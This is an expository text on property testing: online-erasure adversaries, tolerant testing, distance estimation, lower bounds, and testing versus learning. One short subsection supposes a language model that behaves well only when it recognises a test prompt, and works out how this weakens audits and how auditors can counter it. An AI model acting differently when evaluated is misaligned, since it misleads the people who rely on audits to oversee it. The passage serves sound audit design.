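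The three-query linearity test fails even if t = 1, because the adversary can erase f(x + y) once the checker has queried f(x) and f(y). The checker therefore has to make its last query hard to predict. The test in *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) queries 2k random points, picks k of them at random, and checks whether the values at those k points add up to the value at the sum of the points. The number k must be even, because for odd k the function x₁ + 1 would always pass, although it is at distance 1/2 from linear.

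With k = 10, the 20 points have 184,756 possible sums of ten. An adversary who erases 100 entries per query can erase at most 2,000 of them before the last query, so that query hits an erased entry only about 1% of the time. The Fourier argument for the three-query test, with eleventh powers instead of cubes, shows that a round without erasures rejects any function at distance 0.1 or more with probability at least 43%. Six rounds, or 126 queries, therefore reject such a function with probability at least 95%, whereas 33 queries were enough without an adversary.

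For constant ε, the number of queries only has to grow as log t. Slower growth isn't enough, because an adversary facing at most log₂ t queries can erase every sum of the points queried so far. The tester by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also works if the adversary changes values instead of erasing them, or saves up erasures for later. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) also allows for adversaries who save up in this way.

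Sortedness becomes impossible to test if the adversary erases one entry per query. To see why, divide a list into neighbouring pairs, and let the i-th pair contain only the numbers 2i − 1 and 2i. In one version of the list, a coin flip picks one of the two numbers for each pair, and the pair contains that number twice, so the list is sorted. In the other version, each pair contains both numbers in random order. About half of the pairs are then out of order, so the list is at distance about 1/4 from sorted.

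Whenever the checker queries an entry, the adversary erases the other entry in its pair. The checker then sees one coin flip per pair in both versions, so it can't tell them apart even if it reads every remaining entry. Here each entry can reveal a violation only together with the other entry in its pair, whereas in the linearity test each value takes part in far more checks than the adversary can block.

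The impossibility depends on the adversary acting between the two queries. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that sortedness becomes testable again if the checker can request two entries at once, or if the adversary erases at most a small constant times ε entries per query. So an inspector who fears that records will disappear should request related records together. Lists with few distinct values also remain testable. For lists of zeros and ones, O(1/ε) queries are enough for constant t, because each misplaced entry conflicts with many others.

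Polynomials of higher degree can still be tested, but this takes more queries. *Adversarial Low Degree Testing* (2023) gave the first testers that work under online erasures for all degrees and field sizes. Kelman, Meir and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary*, reduced the number of queries to about (log t)^d for fixed degree d and field size, which matches the lower bound up to constant factors. Their tester picks a random subspace (a set of inputs closed under addition) and queries random points inside it.

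A subspace of 24 dimensions over bits has about 16.8 million points. If the checker queries 35 random points in it, an adversary who erases 1,000 points per query has less than a 4% chance of erasing any of them before the checker reads it. Any 25 points in this subspace include some that add up to zero, and a linear function's values at those points must also add up to zero. The 35 queries therefore provide at least 11 independent checks. If the checker drew its points from all n-bit strings, it would need more than n of them. A polynomial of degree 2 on the same subspace has 301 coefficients, so the checker needs more than 301 points to find a contradiction. The number of queries needed therefore rises with the degree.

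### Models that recognise a test

A language model could also answer more carefully whenever it recognises a test prompt. Suppose it misbehaves on 1% of ordinary requests but recognises 90% of test prompts and behaves well on all of those. Each test prompt then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. The usual 299 prompts have only a 26% chance of detecting it, and raising that to 95% takes 2,995 prompts. If the model recognises every test prompt, no sample is large enough. As in endpoint audits, using ordinary requests as test prompts reduces this risk, provided the auditor also sends them through the same channel as other traffic. The auditor can also check whether a separate classifier can distinguish the test prompts from real requests. If it can, the model may be able to as well, though the model might also recognise tests by cues that the classifier misses.

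## Allowing for small faults: tolerant testing and distance estimation

Few real objects are perfect. A program that is right on 99% of inputs may be good enough for its users, but an ordinary tester is not guaranteed to accept or reject it. The 30-round linearity test rejects at the first failed round, so it rejects a function with 1% wrong values about 60% of the time.

A single misplaced entry can make the binary-search test reject a nearly sorted list. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) gives the example 1, 2, …, N/2 − 1, N, N/2, …, N − 1, with the largest entry in the middle. Changing that entry sorts the list, so its distance from sorted is 1/N. But every binary search starts at the middle entry, and a search for anything in the right half finds the larger number N, turns left and fails. Half of all searches fail, so the 200-round test almost always rejects. The list 2, 1,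 4, 3, … has the same failure rate at distance 1/2, so the share of failed searches is not an estimate of the distance.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, introduced testers that must also accept objects with a few faults. A tolerant tester has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂, and meets two conditions:

1. If f is ε₁-close to the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
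2. If f is ε₂-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

An ordinary tester has ε₁ = 0. A tolerant tester may still give either answer for objects between the thresholds, and the width of that range is the tolerance gap, g = ε₂ − ε₁.

A tolerant tester usually can't prove that its rejection is correct. If it has made at most ε₁N queries, we can take any object with the property and overwrite the queried places with the answers the tester saw. The result is ε₁-close and gives the same answers, so they can't prove that the object is further away. For a million entries and ε₁ = 1%, a tester that never rejects a close object needs more than 10,000 queries.

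Tolerant testing is nearly the same task as estimating the distance. With an estimator accurate to within g/2, the tester accepts if the estimate is at most the midpoint of ε₁ and ε₂.

In the other direction, a tolerant tester that works for all thresholds can find the distance by a search. The first run uses thresholds 1/3 and 2/3. If the tester accepts, the distance is probably at most 2/3, and if it rejects, the distance is probably more than 1/3. Either way, the search discards a third of the range and continues in the rest. Ten steps reduce the range to less than two percentage points, so its midpoint is within one point of the true distance. Taking a majority vote over 96 runs at each step keeps the total chance of error at 5%. Because this requires so many runs, a direct estimator is better where one exists.

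### Tolerance that comes free

Some ordinary testers already accept objects with very few faults. Suppose a tester makes q queries and each one, taken alone, is equally likely to land anywhere. If f differs from a perfect object in a share ε₁ of places, the chance that at least one query lands on a difference is at most qε₁. If none does, the tester gets the same answers as it would from the perfect object. A tester with one-sided error always accepts the perfect object, so it accepts f with probability at least 90% if ε₁ is at most 1/(10q).

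Each query of the linearity test is uniformly random, so the version with 33 queries tolerates wrong values on about 0.3% of inputs. Dense-graph testers that query all pairs among randomly chosen vertices are tolerant in the same way. With 100 vertices, they make 4,950 queries, so they tolerate changes to about 1 in 50,000 pairs.

The binary-search test has no such guarantee because every round queries the middle entry. A designer who relies on free tolerance should therefore check how often the test queries each place, since a fault in a frequently queried place is more likely to make the test reject.

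### The linearity test as an estimator

The linearity test can tolerate more faults if it counts failed rounds instead of rejecting at the first one. If f is at distance D from linear, a round fails with probability between D and 3D. The failure rate is at most 0.03 at distance 0.01, and at least 0.05 at distance 0.05 or more. Telling these two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,000 rounds. These bounds alone can't separate distance 0.01 from 0.02, because a failure rate of 0.025 would fit both.

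The sharper lower bound from the earlier section, 3D − 6D², solves this problem. At distance 0.02 or more, the failure rate is at least 0.0576, so 700 rounds are enough if the checker rejects at 30 or more failures. Separating 0.01 from 0.05 now takes only 80 rounds if the checker rejects at six or more failures.

When the distance is small, a third of the failure rate is a good estimate of it. A true failure rate of 3% means the distance is between 1% and 1.03%. But at a failure rate of 40%, the bounds allow any distance from about 13% to 40%, so counting failures gives only a rough estimate for functions that are badly wrong.

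### Counting faults that don't overlap

To estimate how far a list is from sorted, an algorithm can count out-of-order pairs that share no entries. Suppose we pick such pairs until no more can be picked, and end up with k pairs. Any repair must overwrite at least one entry in each pair. Overwriting all 2k entries is enough, because the others are already in order. The distance is therefore between k/N and 2k/N, where N is the length of the list.

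Parnas and colleagues estimate such a count without reading the whole list. In Ron's account, the left half contains exactly as many entries above the median as the right half contains at or below it. Pairing these entries gives out-of-order pairs, and sampling gives a rough count of them. The list with one misplaced entry has only one such pair. The remaining out-of-order pairs lie within a half, so the estimator repeats the step on smaller and smaller parts, following only a few random paths. It distinguishes distance ε₁ from 2ε₁ + g with a number of queries polynomial in log N and 1/g. Michael Saks and C. Seshadhri later replaced the factor of 2 with any constant above 1, and the number of queries is still polynomial in log N for constant distances.

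Levi and Meiri (2026), in *Tolerant Testers for Subgraph-Freeness*, use the same idea for triangles in sparse graphs. If the picking ends with k triangles that share no edges, destroying every triangle in the graph takes between k and 3k deletions. Their tester therefore separates graphs that are ε-close to triangle-free from those that are slightly more than 3ε-far, as a share of the graph's edges. It works in three stages:

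1. Ignore edges between two hubs. There are few such edges, and every remaining triangle has at most one hub, so the tester can find it from a corner with few neighbours.
2. Estimate the number of remaining triangles by sampling.
3. Put the triangles in random order and estimate what share of them a greedy procedure would pick. To decide whether it would pick a given triangle, the tester only has to check earlier triangles that share an edge with it, then those that share an edge with them, and so on. On average, this search is short.

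The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the graph, as long as vertices have at least a constant number of neighbours on average. For constant ε, it grows roughly as the cube of the arboricity, which is the smallest number of cycle-free parts into which the edges can be divided. The arboricity of a planar graph is at most three, even if some vertices have very many neighbours.

The factor of 3 can't be removed entirely. Levi and Meiri point out that estimating the distance from triangle-free closely enough takes a number of queries proportional to n, even if every vertex has few neighbours. Their method also works for larger cliques and some other patterns, but not for four-cycles, for which even ordinary testing needs about n^(1/4) queries.

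For connectivity, the estimate needs no such factor. Without a degree limit, connecting a graph with c components takes exactly c − 1 new edges. If each vertex gets the value 1 divided by the size of its component, the values in every component add up to 1, so the total is c. The checker can estimate the average value from random vertices, using 0 for any vertex whose component is large. In a graph with a million vertices and five million edges, 2,952 searches, each stopping after 80 vertices, estimate the distance to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

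### Dense graphs: every tester gives an estimator

In the dense model, *Testing versus estimation of graph properties* (Fischer and Newman, 2007) proved that every graph property testable with a constant number of queries also has a distance estimator that uses a constant number. The proof used the regularity lemma, so the estimator's query count could be a tower of exponentials in the tester's. *Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited* (Gishboliner, Kushnir and Shapira, 2023) reduced this to a double exponential, and to a single exponential for hereditary properties.

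Carenini and Seth (2026), in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss*, reduced it to a polynomial for every property. They start with a tester that rejects graphs with the property with probability at most τ, and graphs at distance τ or more with probability at least 2/3. For an input graph G, they consider every possible repaired graph J and define

M(G) = the minimum over all J of dist(G, J) + 2 · Pr[the tester rejects J].

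This minimum is close to the distance from G to the property. The nearest graph with the property gives a total of that distance plus a penalty of at most 2τ. Any J within τ of the property gives a total of at least that distance minus τ. Every other J has a penalty of at least 4/3, which is more than any possible distance.

The estimator can't try every J, but Carenini and Seth show that it needs to try only those that can be described by giving each vertex a short label. The best labelling of a random sample of vertices then requires about as many changes per pair as the best labelling of the whole graph.

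The labels are short only in a relative sense. If the tester samples s vertices, the labels have on the order of s⁶/ε² bits, which is 10¹⁴ for s = 100 and ε = 10%, ignoring constants. The theorem establishes how testing and estimation are related, but it doesn't provide a practical estimator. For particular properties, such as k-colourability, direct methods that use polynomially many queries already exist.

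### A property that is easy to test but hard to test tolerantly

Outside dense graphs, tolerant testing can require far more queries. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) gives a simple example. A valid object consists of n − 1 copies of a function f from {1, …, n} to itself and one copy of its inverse, g. An ordinary tester compares the copies at random places and checks that f(g(i)) = i and g(f(i)) = i for random i. If f takes only half of the possible values, f(g(i)) = i fails for at least half of all i, so a few rounds are enough to detect the fault.

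But g makes up only 1/n of the object. A tolerant tester must accept an object with a correct f and a meaningless g, so it has to find out from f alone whether f has an inverse. If f takes every value in its range exactly twice, the only evidence that it has no inverse is a repeated value. For n = 1,000,000, looking up 100 values of f finds a repeat with a probability of about 0.5%. The number of queries must grow as √n, as in the uniformity test.

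Fischer and Fortnow constructed a property of bit strings that an ordinary tester can check with a constant number of queries, while a tolerant tester with ε₂ = 1/4 needs at least N^c queries for some constant c > 0, however small the constant ε₁ is. In 2020, Omri Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found properties for which tolerant testing takes nearly N queries.

### What tolerance costs for juntas

The ordinary junta tester rejects as soon as it finds k + 1 variables that matter, even if one of them matters only very rarely. Suppose a lender's classifier approves applicants when at least two of three facts are favourable, but gives the opposite answer on a random 1% of inputs. These exceptions can make any of the 10,000 variables affect some decision. The earlier 76-round audit, with k = 3 and ε = 10%, would reject this classifier about three times in four.

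If the lender names the three facts, tolerant testing takes few queries. The auditor only has to estimate the influence of all the other variables together, by counting how often giving them fresh random values changes the decision. By the 2p(1 − p) formula behind the ordinary junta test, this influence is between one and two times the distance from the nearest function of those three facts. Five hundred rounds (1,000 queries) are enough to distinguish a distance of 1% from one of 5% if the auditor rejects when the decision changes in 17 or more rounds.

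The difficulty is not knowing which k variables to keep. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) gave the best known adaptive tester in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*. It uses 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) queries for a constant gap, compared with about k log k for ordinary testing. Non-adaptive testers need about 2^√k queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and that many are enough. Adaptivity therefore helps much more here than in ordinary junta testing.

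Nobody knows whether adaptive testers need exponentially many queries. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, describe the best general lower bound as k^Ω(log(1/g)), which is only polynomial in k when the gap is constant. Even for distinguishing distance 0.01 from distance 0.49, no one has ruled out a tester that makes polynomially many queries, and no known tester makes far fewer than 2^(k^(1/3)).

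Tolerant testing of whether a function of n bits is monotone is known to need more queries than ordinary testing, at least for non-adaptive testers. Ordinary testing takes about √n queries, but Ron cites a lower bound for tolerant testing that is exponential in n^(1/4).

### What tolerance costs for distributions

The coincidence test for uniformity is also intolerant. Suppose a program that should choose uniformly among a million test cases returns one case 1% of the time and is otherwise correct. Its total variation distance from uniform is about 1%, but 10,000 draws contain about 5,000 coincidences, nearly all between copies of that case. A program that never uses half of the cases produces only about 100. The test rejects above 72 coincidences, so it is much more certain to reject the nearly correct program than the one that omits half of the cases.

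Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, reduce the effect of such values by dividing each value's contribution by an estimate that grows with its deviation. Their bounds use the sum of all differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. With ε₁ and ε₂ measured in this way, comparing a source with a known distribution takes at most on the order of

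√N/ε₂² + N · max(ρ, ρ²) draws, where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

Tolerance adds the second term, and the lower bound differs only by a factor of log N in that term. The table uses this formula, without its constant, for a program with a million test cases that should fail at a total variation distance of 50% or more.

| Total variation distance the test must accept | Order of draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 |
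| 1% | 21,000 |
| 10% | 201,000 |

Gregory and Paul Valiant showed that when ε₂ is constant and ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of draws needed is of exact order N/log N. Tolerance up to about 1/√N does not change the order of the total, but even 1% tolerance takes 20 times as many draws as exact comparison here. The test does not need ε₁ in advance, because the number of draws determines how much deviation it tolerates.

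### Choosing the two thresholds

The upper threshold, ε₂, should depend on how much harm faults do. Suppose a program that should compute a parity answers 20,000 requests a day, each wrong answer takes up a minute of staff time, and the staff can spare 1,000 minutes a day. They can then handle at most 5% wrong answers, so ε₂ = 5%. This calculation works only if the harms from separate faults add up and the requests resemble the test's inputs. If a single wrong answer could be a disaster, a limit on the share of faults is the wrong requirement.

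The lower threshold, ε₁, should match the share of faults in objects that the user would not want rejected. If earlier versions of the program had errors on up to 1% of inputs and still worked well, ε₁ should be at least 1%. A lower value saves queries, but the tester then rejects more good programs, and someone has to investigate each rejection.

The number of rounds limits how close together the thresholds can be. For the linearity test with ε₂ = 5%, the following numbers of rounds keep both error probabilities below 5%.

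| ε₁ | Reject at this many failed rounds | Rounds | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 63 |
| 1% | 6 | 80 | 240 |
| 2% | 17 | 180 | 540 |
| 3% | 65 | 580 | 1,740 |
| 4% | 701 | 5,500 | 16,500 |

Raising ε₁ from 1% to 2% takes 300 more queries, while raising it from 3% to 4% takes nearly 15,000 more. If the budget is too small, the designer has to weigh the cost of investigating more good objects (a lower ε₁) against the harm from accepting worse ones (a higher ε₂). Some properties limit the choice whatever the budget. With the triangle tester, for example, an auditor who must accept graphs at distance 2% can promise to reject only those whose distance is somewhat above 6%.

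## Recognising properties that cannot be spot-checked

Some properties cannot be tested well by looking at a few places, however those places are chosen. The difficulty of deciding a property exactly is a poor guide to whether it can be tested this way. An exact check for an even number of ones must read every bit, but the tester described earlier reads none. Other properties are easy to decide after reading the whole object, yet every tester for them must read a constant fraction of it.

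### Two random objects that look alike

A proof that no q-query tester exists must rule out every way of choosing q places to look. Yao's principle reduces this to finding one probability distribution over objects on which every deterministic q-query method often fails.

Raskhodnikova proves it with a table that has a row for each object and a column for each deterministic method that makes q queries. A cell contains 1 if the method is right about the object and 0 if it is wrong. A randomised tester picks a column at random. Suppose we can draw rows at random so that every column is wrong with probability above 1/3. Then a randomly picked column is also wrong with probability above 1/3. This probability is an average over the rows, so the tester is wrong that often on at least one row.

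Most proofs draw the object from one of two sources, one that produces objects with the property and one that produces objects ε-far from it. A tester must accept objects from the first source with probability at least 2/3 and objects from the second with probability at most 1/3. If no method with q queries separates the sources that clearly, every tester needs more than q queries. Goldreich (2016) notes in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques* that two such sources exist whenever a property needs more than q queries, so this approach can always prove the bound.

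One example is a linear code that encodes 500-bit messages using 1,000 randomly chosen sets of message positions. Each message produces a string of 1,000 bits, one for each set, and each bit is the parity of the message bits in its set. The checker knows the sets. A string has the property if some message produces it.

The first source picks a random message and returns its string. The second returns 1,000 coin flips.

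1. *Any 50 bits look the same.* If no combination of 50 or fewer output bits always adds up to 0, then any 50 bits of the first source's string are independent coin flips. There are fewer than 2^287 such combinations, and each always adds up to 0 with probability 1/2^500 over the choice of sets, so practically every choice works.
2. *Coin flips are far from the property.* There are at most 2^500 valid strings, and each has fewer than 2^469 strings within distance 0.1. Together these are less than one in two billion of the 2^1,000 possible strings.

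With 50 queries, a tester sees independent coin flips from either source. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because each new answer is a fair coin flip regardless of the earlier ones. A tester therefore needs more than 50 queries, or 5% of the string, and longer strings require the same share. A tester that reads the whole string can decide whether it has the property with ordinary linear algebra.

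### Turning a tester into a conversation

Lower bounds can also come from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about their combined data. Blais, Brody and Matulef apply this to testing whether f is the parity of exactly k of its n variables in *Property Testing Lower Bounds Via Communication Complexity*. The three-query linearity test can show that f is close to a parity, but not how many variables that parity has.

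Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of k/2 numbers between 1 and n. They know that the sets share at most one number, and they want to find out whether they share any. They have access to the same random bits and may be wrong with probability 1/3. For k up to n/2, they still have to exchange Ω(k) bits, a result from the early 1990s. A tester would let them solve the problem as follows:

1. Alice takes the parity of the variables in her set, and Bob takes the parity of those in his.
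2. They consider the sum h of the two parities. A variable in both sets cancels out, so h has k variables if the sets share no number and k − 2 if they share one.
3. They both run the tester on h with the same random bits, so both know which input x it queries next. Alice sends the value of her parity at x and Bob sends the value of his. Each adds the two bits to get h(x).
4. They conclude that the sets share no number if the tester accepts.

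If Alice has {1, 4, 7} and Bob has {2, 4, 9}, for example, h is the parity of four variables (1, 2, 7 and 9) instead of six. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so h is at distance 1/2 from every parity of six variables, and the tester must reject it with probability at least 2/3.

A tester with q queries therefore gives a conversation of 2q bits, so q must be at least of order k. If k is greater than n/2, the bound is of order n − k, because adding the parity of all n bits to f turns a parity of k variables into one of n − k. Sağlam's later bound of k log k matches the best known tester. For non-adaptive testers, that bound also follows from the communication argument, because Alice can send all her answers in one message and, as *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing* notes, a one-way conversation needs Ω(k log k) bits.

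The method works whenever two people can jointly compute each entry of the object by exchanging few bits. If computing an entry takes at most B bits and answering the question takes at least C, a tester needs at least C/B queries. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) uses the same disjointness problem for linear functions with real values. *Distribution Testing Lower Bounds via Reductions from Communication Complexity*, by Blais, Canonne and Gur, extends the method to testers that draw samples from a distribution.

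### Constraints that fail one at a time

The table of a parity function on n variables has 2^n values, so even n queries read only a tiny fraction of it. For some other properties, the checker has to read a constant fraction of the object, even though three bits are enough to prove that an object lacks the property.

Hard properties lack a feature that makes some properties easy to test, which is that many constraints can add up to one involving only a few bits. Suppose all bits of a string should be equal, which we can write as n − 1 constraints, each requiring two neighbouring bits to add up to 0 modulo 2. A string with zeros in the left half and ones in the right half is at distance 1/2 from the property but violates only one constraint, so checking a few random constraints will almost certainly miss it. But if we add all the constraints between positions i and j, every bit in between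 cancels, leaving the constraint that bits i and j are equal. Two queries can therefore check the sum of up to n − 1 constraints, and a random pair of bits exposes the bad string about half the time.

Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, construct constraints that can't be checked many at a time by reading a few bits. Each constraint requires a few randomly chosen bits to add up to 0 modulo 2, and the checker is given the full list of constraints. Random constraints overlap so little that the sum of many of them still involves a constant fraction of the n bits. A checker that reads fewer bits than that can only evaluate sums of relatively few constraints.

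The bad strings in the proof violate one random constraint and satisfy all the others. A checker that makes too few queries will probably miss the violated constraint, and then some valid string matches everything it has read.

These strings are nevertheless far from the property. If x is a bad string and y a valid one, their sum x + y has a 1 exactly where they differ, and it violates the same single constraint as x. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that every string violating exactly one constraint has at least εn ones, so x and y differ in at least εn places.

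For any property defined by linear constraints, adaptive queries and two-sided error don't reduce the number of queries a checker needs. The checker can't know the sum of the bits in a constraint until it has read all of them, so partial answers don't help it choose where to look next.

Each constraint can be split into constraints on three bits by adding some extra bits, and testing still takes Ω(n) queries. If every constraint involves only two bits, O(√n) queries are always enough.

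The constant in this bound is extremely small, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimise it. With the settings in the proof, the share that a tester must read is below 10^−26 even before the constraints are split, so the theorem guarantees nothing about strings of practical length. The linear code above has a much larger constant, 5%, but each of its constraints involves more than 50 bits.

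### Three colours in sparse graphs

The checker in the previous example knows the constraints and queries a proposed solution. In graph colouring, the edges are the constraints, and the checker has to find out whether any solution exists. Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan proved in *A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs* (2002) that this takes Ω(n) queries for three colours.

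A tester with one-sided error must accept if it can colour the part of the graph it has seen. It therefore fails on any graph that is far from three-colourable but has only three-colourable small parts. A random graph in which each vertex has 110 edges is almost certainly such a graph:

- *Every colouring violates many edges.* With three colours, about a third of all pairs of vertices or more have the same colour, so we can expect a colouring to violate about a third of the edges. There are 3^n colourings, but there are enough edges that almost certainly none of them violates fewer than 13%.
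- *Small parts are three-colourable.* Take a smallest part that isn't. Each of its vertices has at least three neighbours in that part, because we could colour a vertex with only two neighbours last. So a part with s vertices has at least 1.5s edges. Small parts of a random graph are almost like trees, which have fewer than s edges. With a billion vertices, it is very unlikely that any part of up to 100 vertices has 1.5s edges.

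For testers with two-sided error, the proof starts from a list of equations, each setting the sum of three bits to 0 or 1. In one version, the right-hand sides match a secret solution, while in the other they are coin flips, and no assignment of the bits satisfies many more than half of the equations. Bogdanov and colleagues choose the left-hand sides so that any δn of them are linearly independent, for some constant δ. As in the linear code, any δn right-hand sides then look like coin flips in both versions.

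They then translate the equations into a graph. A solvable list becomes a three-colourable graph, and a list far from solvable becomes a graph far from three-colourable. Answering each query to the graph takes a constant number of queries to the equations, so a fast tester for three-colourability would also give a fast tester for the equations.

Two-colourability needs only about √n queries because each constraint involves two vertices. The constraints along a cycle are dependent, and a tester can find short cycles. With three bits per equation, every set of at most δn equations is independent.

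Restricting the graphs or using a quantum computer doesn't necessarily reduce the number of queries needed. *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Max Cut, Max E2Lin(q), and Unique Label Cover* (2022) shows that the linear lower bound for testing three-colourability also holds on well-connected graphs, and *Quantum property testing in sparse directed graphs* (2024) proves the same bound for quantum testers. *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model* (2026) reduces three-colourability to tolerant testing of whether a directed graph has no cycles, which therefore also needs a linear number of queries.

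*Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries* (Fei, 2025) generalises the result to problems that ask whether all the constraints in a list, each of a given type, can be satisfied at once. If each variable appears in a bounded number of constraints, every such problem known to be NP-hard needs Ω(n) queries. Systems of linear equations with three variables per equation also need Ω(n) queries, although linear algebra solves them in polynomial time. The table shows that problems can be easy or hard to test whether they are easy or hard to decide.

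| Property | Deciding it exactly | Testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of ones | Easy, but requires every bit | No queries for ε of at least 1/N |
| Belonging to the linear code | Polynomial time | More than 5% of the bits |
| Solvable equations, three variables each, bounded degree | Polynomial time | A constant share of the equations |
| Three-colourability, dense graphs | NP-complete | A constant number of queries for each ε |
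| Three-colourability, bounded degree | NP-complete | A constant share of the graph |

### Signs that a property will resist

One warning sign is that whatever a checker reads of a far object could also be part of an object with the property. Ben-Sasson and colleagues credit Madhu Sudan with a simple example. Over the field with 101 numbers, any 51 values fit some polynomial of degree at most 50, so a one-sided tester for such polynomials must read at least 52 of the 101 values. Because the constraints are linear, the same minimum applies to two-sided testers.

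For properties with other kinds of constraints, such as "more than half of the bits are ones", this sign rules out only one-sided testers.

Another warning sign is a lack of redundancy among the constraints. The table of a function with 20 input bits has about a million values, and the linearity test can choose from about 183 billion three-value constraints. A well-chosen list of 1,048,556 constraints would be enough to define linearity, but the redundant ones ensure that a function far from linear violates a large share of the total. The random constraints of Ben-Sasson and colleagues have no redundancy, so a string can be far from every string that satisfies them all and still violate just one.

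Testability also depends on how many constraints each bit appears in. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* considers constraints that each require at least one of several bits to have a given value. The property is testable if every bit appears at most twice, but may not be if bits appear three times.

A designer can also apply Yao's principle directly by trying to write two generators, one for objects that have the property and one for objects far from having it, whose outputs look the same in any few places. If the designer succeeds, no tester can work with that many queries. If not, the property may still be hard to test, because the designer may have missed a suitable pair.

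### What a designer can change

*Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) constructs a property for which every tester needs Ω(n/log n) queries, but a full check takes only O(n log n) time. If the whole object is available and practical to read, it is better to check such a property in full than to look for a spot-check.

When a property cannot be spot-checked, the designer can sometimes change the representation or the property. Testing three-colourability takes a constant number of queries in the dense model, but this only helps if the graph has on the order of n² edges. In a sparse graph, the designer can instead test a narrower property, such as being both planar and three-colourable. This takes a constant number of queries because every graph with the property is planar, and planar graphs break into small pieces when we remove a few edges.

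A designer can change how distance is measured, using the share of violated constraints instead of the share of bits that need changing. Checking 299 random three-bit constraints takes at most 897 queries, and if they all hold, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all constraints fail. This is the right measure if each violation does separate harm, as when each constraint in a timetable prevents one clash. It gives no protection against an object that violates only one constraint but needs changes everywhere to repair.

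Relaxing an exact count can also help, but only if the designer relaxes it enough. Blais and colleagues show that distinguishing functions of k variables from functions that are far from every function of at most k + √k variables still takes about k queries. Distinguishing a parity of k variables from a parity of at least 2k takes far fewer. For large k, the checker can query random inputs in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.35/k. A parity of k variables outputs 1 about 25% of the time, and a parity of 2k or more does so at least 37% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 400 queries are enough to tell the two apart with 95% confidence, whether k is a thousand or a million.

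Suppose we encode a string as a table of the parities of all subsets of its bits. The table is a linear function, and its value at the all-ones input shows whether the string has an even number of ones. Eleven rounds of the linearity test and two self-corrected readings of that value take 37 queries. With at least 95% probability, they reject any table that differs in at least 10% of its entries from every valid table for a string with an even number of ones.

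But a string of only 20 bits needs a table with about a million entries, and whoever builds the table must read the string correctly. A table for a string that differs in one bit is also linear, and it gives the opposite answer.

Whether a property can be spot-checked can depend on what a query reveals. Suppose we want to test whether every page in a network of n linked pages can be reached from every other page. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a result that this takes Ω(√n) queries if each page lists only its outgoing links, but a constant number if it also lists its incoming ones. A page with no incoming links can't be reached from any other page. If 1% of pages are like this, checking the incoming links of 299 random pages finds one of them with 95% probability. With outgoing links alone, no single query can show that a page has no incoming links.

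## Choosing between testing an object and learning it

A checker can learn an object instead of testing it for a property, by building an approximate copy of it from queries or samples. The copy is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because it predicts values the checker never looked up. Depending on the property, learning can take barely more queries than testing or a thousand times as many.

### Turning a learner into a tester

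A learner for a class of functions receives values of an unknown function f, with a promise that f belongs to the class. With high probability, it must output a function h, its hypothesis, that is close to f. A proper learner only ever outputs members of the class. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, turn any proper learner into a tester:

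1. Run the learner on f, asking for a hypothesis within distance ε/2. Reject if it outputs nothing.
2. Draw on the order of 1/ε fresh random inputs and compare h with f on each.
3. Accept if h and f disagree on less than a share 3ε/4 of them, and otherwise reject.

If f is in the class, h is probably within ε/2 of f and passes the comparison. If f is ε-far from the class, the promise is false and the learner may output a useless hypothesis, but h still belongs to the class, so it disagrees with f on more than a fraction ε of inputs and probably fails. For ε = 10%, comparing h with f on 400 fresh inputs gives a wrong verdict with probability below 4%. The inputs must be fresh because the learner chose h to fit the earlier ones.

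If h could lie outside the class, a good match between h and f would not show that f is close to the class. Suppose a lender's rule is supposed to approve exactly those applicants who meet every condition on at least one of three lists (a DNF formula with three terms). An applicant then qualifies exactly when they meet at least one condition in every triple formed by taking one condition from each list. A learner can therefore start with all possible triples of conditions and delete every triple in which some approved applicant in the sample meets none of the conditions. It then approves anyone who meets at least one condition in each remaining triple.

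This learner is fast and accurate, but the rule it produces may not correspond to any three lists. It would copy some rules about triples that are far from every three-list rule just as well, so the tester would wrongly accept them.

Finding three lists that fit the sample is much harder. Even deciding whether any exist for t labelled examples is NP-complete. A fast distribution-free tester could decide this if we drew its samples uniformly at random from the t examples and set ε below 1/t. If no three lists fit, every three-list rule gets at least one example wrong, so the labels are ε-far from the class. Goldreich and colleagues conclude that some classes are easy to learn but hard to test, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. The obstacle is computing time, since a modest number of samples is enough.

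### How much testing can save

Testing needs far fewer samples than learning when a property restricts only part of the function. Suppose a lender's classifier must approve every applicant who has a guarantor but may approve or reject anyone else. If it breaks this rule for more than 1% of applicants, a random sample of 299 will include at least one of them with at least 95% probability. Learning the classifier could take a number of samples exponential in the number of facts about each applicant, because the rule allows any pattern of decisions for applicants without a guarantor.

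The table compares the two tasks at ε = 10%, using the testers described earlier.

| Class | Queries to learn | Queries to test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 33 |
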